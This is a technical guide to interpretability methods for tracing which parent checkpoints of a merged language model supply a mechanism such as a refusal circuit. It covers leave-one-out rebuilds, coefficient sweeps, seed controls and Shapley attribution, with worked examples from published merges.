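A researcher who has a merge's parents can rebuild the merge without one of them and check whether the mechanism is still present. Building such variants takes little time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes merging five versions of a 375-billion-weight model in a few minutes. Most of the effort goes into measuring the mechanism in every variant and ruling out other explanations for what changes.

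### Score the starting checkpoint, the parents and the merge

Before looking at the parents, the researcher writes down what the mechanism is and how to measure it. Someone who picks the measure afterwards can easily choose one that favours a particular parent. For refusal, the mechanism could be the connection from features for harmful requests to the refusal direction, and the measure could be the share of refusals that disappear when the researcher ablates this connection.

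The definition should specify whether the circuit has to use the same components in every model. If it does, a parent that refuses through other components scores zero. If the researcher instead searches for a circuit in each model separately, that parent scores well, though its circuit may be unrelated to the one in the merge. Reporting both scores is safest.

Measuring refusals as a percentage can also make two independent effects look as if they interact. Suppose the starting checkpoint refuses 1% of a set of prompts, and each parent's changes alone raise this to 10%. If the effects add in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of refusing), both sets of changes together give 55%. Adding the percentage-point increases would predict only 19%. A researcher should therefore record the strength of the underlying signal as well as how often the model refuses.

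Broad averages are a poor measure. Siye Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compared merging, joint RL and distillation using the same experts. Their average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but scores on a single benchmark differed by up to 8.6 points.

The next step is to apply the measure to the last checkpoint that all the parents share, to every parent, and to the merge.

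| Starting checkpoint | Parents | Merge | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present in all | Present | The mechanism is older than the parents |
| Absent | Present in all | Present | Training produced it in every run |
| Absent | Present in one | Present | One run produced it |
| Absent | Present in one | Absent | Merging diluted or cancelled it |
| Absent | Absent in all | Present | Merging assembled it, or pushed a weak signal over a threshold |

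It is important to score every parent, even those that seem irrelevant. In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) put a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model through SFT, then ran RL from that checkpoint separately in five domains. The table gives the models' scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Score | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 56.0 | – |
| Mathematics expert | 77.7 | 21.6 |
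| Instruction-following expert | 67.8 | 11.8 |
| Science expert | 64.7 | 8.7 |
| Coding expert | 61.6 | 5.6 |
| Tool-use expert | 57.6 | 1.6 |
| Best merge of all five | 81.2 | 25.1 |

The experts' separate gains total 49 points, nearly twice the merge's gain, so those gains must overlap. Someone who tested only the mathematics expert would credit it with most of the merge's improvement and miss that training a model to follow precise instructions produced a gain about half as large.

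### Rebuild the merge without each parent

Before removing anything, the researcher should rebuild the full merge and compare it with the released weights. If they differ by more than rounding error, something in the reconstructed recipe is wrong.

There are two ways to remove parent j from a weighted average whose coefficients add up to 1. The researcher can set its task vector to zero:

θ = θ_0 + Σ_{i≠j} λ_i τ_i

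or also renormalize the remaining coefficients so that they add up to 1 again:

θ = θ_0 + Σ_{i≠j} [λ_i / (1 − λ_j)] τ_i

Zeroing replaces the parent with the starting checkpoint and leaves the other parents' contributions unchanged, so it measures how much the merged model depends on that parent's changes. Renormalizing produces the model that the developer would probably have built without that parent.

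The results can differ a lot. Suppose three parents, A, B and C, have equal shares in the merge. A and B each strengthen a refusal signal by 3, C doesn't affect it, and the effects add.

| Parent removed | Strength after zeroing | Strength after renormalizing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

Removing C makes no difference under zeroing, but it strengthens the signal by half under renormalizing, because C had been diluting the other two parents. If a paper reports only "we removed parent C", the reader can't tell which result to expect.

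Neither version shows what would have happened if the developer had trained a parent differently. To find that out, the researcher needs a replacement parent, such as one trained on the same data without the refusal examples.

With some merging methods, zeroing a parent's changes automatically rescales the other parents' contributions. The K2-Horizon flagship is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. The team merged these sub-networks with RAM, which averages each weight's change over only the parents that changed it. If two parents changed a weight by 4 and 2, the merged change is 3. When the researcher zeroes the second parent's change, RAM averages over the first parent alone, and the merged change rises to 4. To hold the first parent's contribution at 2, the researcher has to keep dividing by two.

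The team merged the attention weights with another method, ISO-merger. It splits each matrix into directions and their strengths, keeps the starting checkpoint's strengths, and combines only the parents' changes to the directions. It calculates the parents' coefficients from how much their changes overlap, so removing one parent changes the coefficients of the rest unless the researcher freezes them.

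Overlaps like this are common. RL changed roughly 30% of the weights in each expert that Wang and colleagues trained. For any two experts, the weights changed in both made up 45% to 48% of those changed in either, compared with 18% expected by chance. This implies that nearly two-thirds of the weights changed in one expert were also changed in the other. Under a rule like RAM's, removing one expert would alter the other's contribution at all of those shared weights.

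### Vary the coefficients

Removing a parent tests only two values of its coefficient. Trying several values shows how the mechanism depends on each parent, and can separate histories that produce identical merges. In the earlier example of a refusal circuit with a writing weight and a reading weight, the inherited and assembled histories both gave merged weights of (1, 1). With the parents available, the researcher can build other mixtures from the starting weights of (0, 0):

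| Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Strength if inherited from A | Strength if assembled from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If A supplied the whole circuit, the circuit's strength is 4λ_A² and doesn't depend on B's coefficient. If the merge assembled it from parts of both parents, its strength is 4λ_Aλ_B, so it disappears when either coefficient reaches zero.

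Varying the coefficients also helps show whether a merge destroyed a mechanism or only weakened it. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows unusual instructions, Wang and colleagues' SFT model scored 38.4 and their instruction-following expert scored 59.5. A plain average of all five experts scored 40.8, keeping about a ninth of the gain. Task arithmetic, which can give each task vector a coefficient larger than one-fifth, scored 61.6 with the same experts. The plain average must therefore still have contained much of what the instruction-following expert had learned, but at a strength too low to affect most answers.

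At each setting, the researcher should also check how well the model predicts ordinary text. Large coefficients can damage the whole network, and a circuit's failure in a damaged network is weak evidence about where the circuit came from.

### Compare with repeated runs

Even a large drop after removing a parent could reflect an accident of that parent's training run. The best control is to retrain the parent with the same data and settings but a different seed, then replace the original with the new version in the merge. If the mechanism survives the swap but not the removal, any run with that data and those settings seems to be enough, which supports attributing the mechanism to the training. If it disappears after the swap, it depended on something peculiar to the original run.

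An assembled circuit could easily fail the swap, because one parent has to write its signal in the direction the other reads, and a parent trained with a new seed may use a slightly different direction. The claim would then hold only for the combination of those two checkpoints, not for their training stages.

Researchers can rarely repeat training many times. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* repeats its training sequences with two extra seeds, for three runs in all. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side, assuming normally distributed scores. Two more runs would reduce that to about 1.2.

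The measurement also needs repeating, because two SAEs trained on the same model can give different results. If a second search for the circuit in an unchanged merge gives 0.6 instead of 0.9, a drop of 0.3 after removing a parent is not evidence that the parent contributed to the circuit.

### When the losses add up to more than the whole

Suppose a circuit scores 0 in the starting checkpoint, 0.1 with the changes from either parent alone, and 0.9 with both. Removing either parent's changes then lowers the score by 0.8. The two drops add up to 1.6, which is more than the circuit's whole score, so they can't be the parents' shares of it. The scores with each parent alone add up to only 0.2, which leaves most of the 0.9 unexplained.

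Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, always add up to the total. The researcher considers every order in which the parents could join the merge and averages how much each one adds. In this example, parent A adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is

(0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45.

Parent B's value is the same, and together they make 0.9. In general, for k parents,

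φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of parents that excludes parent i, |S| is the number of parents in the set, and v is the score of a merge built from those parents. Five parents require 32 scores, including those of the starting checkpoint and the full merge.

The equal split of 0.45 each is correct arithmetic, but it hides the fact that the circuit depends on the combination. Very different circuits give the same split:

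| | Either parent alone | Both parents | Loss from removing either | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Effects add | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.9 |

The last column is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), the part of the score that appears only when the parents are combined. In the first row, it accounts for 0.7 of the score of 0.9. Without RL, a ninth of the circuit would survive, but a reader told that SFT and RL each contributed half might expect half of it to survive. It is therefore better to report the four scores than the two Shapley values.

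Real merges show the same problem. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, Wang and colleagues' SFT model scored 55.9, the coding expert 65.0 and the instruction-following expert 60.8. A merge of the two experts scored 59.3. Instruction-following training adds 4.9 points to the SFT model's score but lowers the coding expert's score by 5.7 when the two experts are merged. Its Shapley value is −0.4, which would suggest that it hardly affects coding.

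The Shapley values also depend on how the researcher removes parents. In the inherited history above, where A supplies the whole circuit, zeroing gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0. Renormalizing gives A 2.5 and B −1.5, because the circuit has a strength of 4 in A alone and adding B dilutes it to 1.

### Merges whose parents are public

The full test is easiest to run on OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI's code repository, *OLMo*, lists the checkpoint name, training settings and seed for each parent of the 7B and 13B base models, along with the pre-training checkpoint the parents started from. For the 7B model, the team trained on the same 50 billion tokens three times, changing only the order of the data, then took a plain average of the three results. These parents already serve as seed repeats of one another. If a mechanism appears in only one of them, the likely cause is chance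 in that run, because all three had the same data.

One of the 13B model's four parents trained for longer than the others, so a researcher who finds a mechanism only in that parent can check whether the mechanism needed the extra training. The team also trained three runs for a 1B model and released one without merging. A researcher could average the three runs and compare the result with the released model to see what averaging would have changed.

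However, all these parents come from midtraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that SFT, DPO and RL came after the merge. The parents are therefore better suited to studying mechanisms for arithmetic, which midtraining was meant to improve, than mechanisms for a chat model's refusals.

K2-Horizon includes a merge at the RL stage of a much larger model:

```
                          +--> search expert ----------+
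                          +--> knowledge-work expert --+
mid-trained checkpoint ---+--> tool-use expert --------+--> MERGE ---> SFT ---> released model
                          +--> reasoning expert -------+
                          +--> instruction expert -----+
```

The team has published the merging code and lists 380 public checkpoints across its six models, including 68 for the flagship. Before planning a test, a researcher should confirm that those 68 include all five experts. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the download page for a compressed version of the flagship, still describes the intermediate checkpoints as forthcoming.

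The published scores leave plenty to test:

| Benchmark | Mid-trained checkpoint | Matching expert | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 37.8 | none | 46.1 |

The team suggests that merging the experts transferred skills to Terminal-Bench, although it had trained no expert for that benchmark. But the report gives no Terminal-Bench scores for the individual experts. The knowledge-work expert was trained with command-line tools, so it might score 46 by itself. Scoring each of the five experts, and each of the five merges that leave one out, would show whether the improvement requires combining them.

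The team also tracked loops across the stages, counting a loop as five or more turns in a row in which the model interrupts a program that seems stuck. Loops occurred in 12.9% of attempts after midtraining, 11.6% after the RL merge, and under 1% from the first phase of SFT onward. Within the loops, the share of turns that exactly repeated the previous commands fell from 61.8% to 0.3% between midtraining and the merge.

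The evidence that SFT removed the loops is good. No merge took place between the two checkpoints, and the data could explain the change. In SFT examples from the same test environment, the model waits in 70.1% of the turns that follow unchanged output, while in comparable data from the end of midtraining it waits in none of 446 such turns. The team's claim that RL stopped the exact repetition is weaker because the comparison spans both RL and the merge. Measuring the repetition in each expert would separate the effect of RL from that of the merge.

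Wang and colleagues' experts are small enough for most laboratories to use. The team released its checkpoints in September 2026 and recommends them for research on merging. Their main advantage is a control that the other two lack, a model trained with RL on all five domains at once. If a mechanism appears in that model too, RL on these data can produce it without merging.

The joint model isn't a perfectly matched control. Its training took 64% of the computing time of the five separate runs, so a mechanism it lacks might have appeared with more training. The two models also differ despite having similar averages across nine benchmarks, 61.2 for the joint model and 61.0 for the best merge. When each model read its own reasoning and judged whether its answer had followed the instructions, the merge scored 79.1 out of 100 and the joint model 27.5.

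Wang and colleagues also compared which test questions each model had learned to answer. In most domains, the merged model's gains matched those of the separate experts more closely than the jointly trained model's gains did. This makes the merged model a better subject for tracing inherited mechanisms and is a reason not to substitute a jointly trained model for it.

*MergeBench* (2025) may be the most useful collection for studying refusal. It provides Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, each fine-tuned for one of five domains, including safety. Some start from Google's finished Gemma 2 9B chat model, so a researcher could use them to study how refusal changes in a new merge, but not how Google originally produced refusal in that model.

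### Separate a stage from what it inherits

Removing parents from a merge can't test a stage that they all share. Every expert that Wang and colleagues trained started from the same SFT model, so no combination of them shows what would happen without SFT. To test that, the researcher needs to change the training sequence.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* shows how to do this. The researchers trained three base models on survey questions that divide two groups of people, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of answers from each group. They used five sequences, in which RL means GRPO, a method that rewards answers for scoring above the average of a batch:

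1. SFT
2. SFT, then DPO
3. SFT, then RL
4. SFT, then DPO, then RL
5. SFT, then RL, then DPO

Comparing pairs of these sequences separates a stage's effect from what was already in the model before that stage. Sequence 2 minus sequence 1 gives the effect of DPO on an SFT model. Sequence 5 minus sequence 3 gives its effect on a model that has also been through RL. If the two differ, the effect of DPO depends on whether RL came before it. For RL, the corresponding comparisons are sequence 3 minus sequence 1 and sequence 4 minus sequence 2. The method doesn't work for SFT, which comes first in every sequence because the models needed it to answer in the right format.

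All five sequences made the models more one-sided than their training data, but the effect was weakest when DPO came before RL and much stronger when it came after. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers hardly vary, which leaves RL little to reward. Someone who studied only sequence 4 might conclude that a model trained with DPO and RL stays fairly close to its data, which is not true of sequence 5.

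A second experiment varied the model that the last stage started from. The researchers used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each further on 11 mixtures of opinions. Another round of SFT largely overwrote the starting preference. Whatever that preference was, the model became neutral when 40% to 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left each model close to its starting preference.

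A preference found in a DPO checkpoint may therefore come from SFT. Models that went through both DPO and RL kept even more of their earlier preference. This may be partly because the two stages before the last one used the same mixture, so these models learned the old preference twice.

The researchers then scaled down the weight change from the final stage, which amounts to varying its coefficient. For Llama models that favoured Democratic answers after two training stages, the table shows the share of those answers that switched to the Republican one.

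| Preference after the first stage | Prompt endorses the other answer | Prompt orders the other answer | Final stage scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 59% |
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% |

All three groups favour Democrats, but the final stage matters far more when it reversed the earlier preference. Scaling it down barely changed the models that the first stage had already made Democratic, which suggests that their preference came mainly from the first stage. However, this evidence concerns answers rather than circuits, and the groups may differ in how strongly they favour Democrats, which would also affect how easily they switch. Results were inconsistent for models that ended up neutral. Scaling down the last stage switched more answers in models that had started Democratic when there were two stages, but in models that had started Republican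 when there were three.

The same reasoning applies when a merge and a training stage come between two checkpoints. The researcher needs four models instead of two. Suppose a circuit has these scores, where the second row averages several complete runs of SFT and RL:

| | One run | Average of several runs |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After SFT and RL | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the table, RL adds 0.3 without averaging and 0.4 with it, while averaging adds 0.2 without RL and 0.3 with it. Someone who compares only a single SFT checkpoint with an averaged RL model will find an increase of 0.6 and may credit it all to RL.

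### Signs that the test has failed

Training after the merge is the most common obstacle. In K2-Horizon, removing an expert from the merge shows how the merged checkpoint depends on it, but the released model also had SFT on 330 billion tokens after the merge. That training could have rebuilt a missing circuit or removed one that the merge contained. The rigorous solution is to repeat the SFT on each merge that leaves out an expert. Adding the original SFT task vector to each of these merges takes less compute, but it assumes that SFT would have changed the weights in the same way from a different starting point.

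Other results should also make a researcher doubt the attribution:

- One parent contains another's training. For the 7B and 3.7B K2-Horizon models, the coding expert started from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics. Removing the mathematics expert from the merge would leave some mathematics training behind.
- Removing a parent that should be irrelevant costs as much as removing the one under study. The circuit may be sensitive to any change in the weights.
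- Zeroing and renormalizing point in opposite directions. The parent's main effect may be dilution.
- The score is near its maximum in every variant. Two parents that each supply a sufficient circuit will then both look unnecessary.
- Copying the circuit's weights from the supposed source into the starting checkpoint, as in Weight Patching, restores nothing. The mechanism may depend on changes outside the circuit that the researcher identified.
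- The merge was chosen with the same test that measures the mechanism. Wang and colleagues picked their best merging method by its average benchmark score, which gives the merge a small advantage over the individual experts. New prompts remove this advantage.
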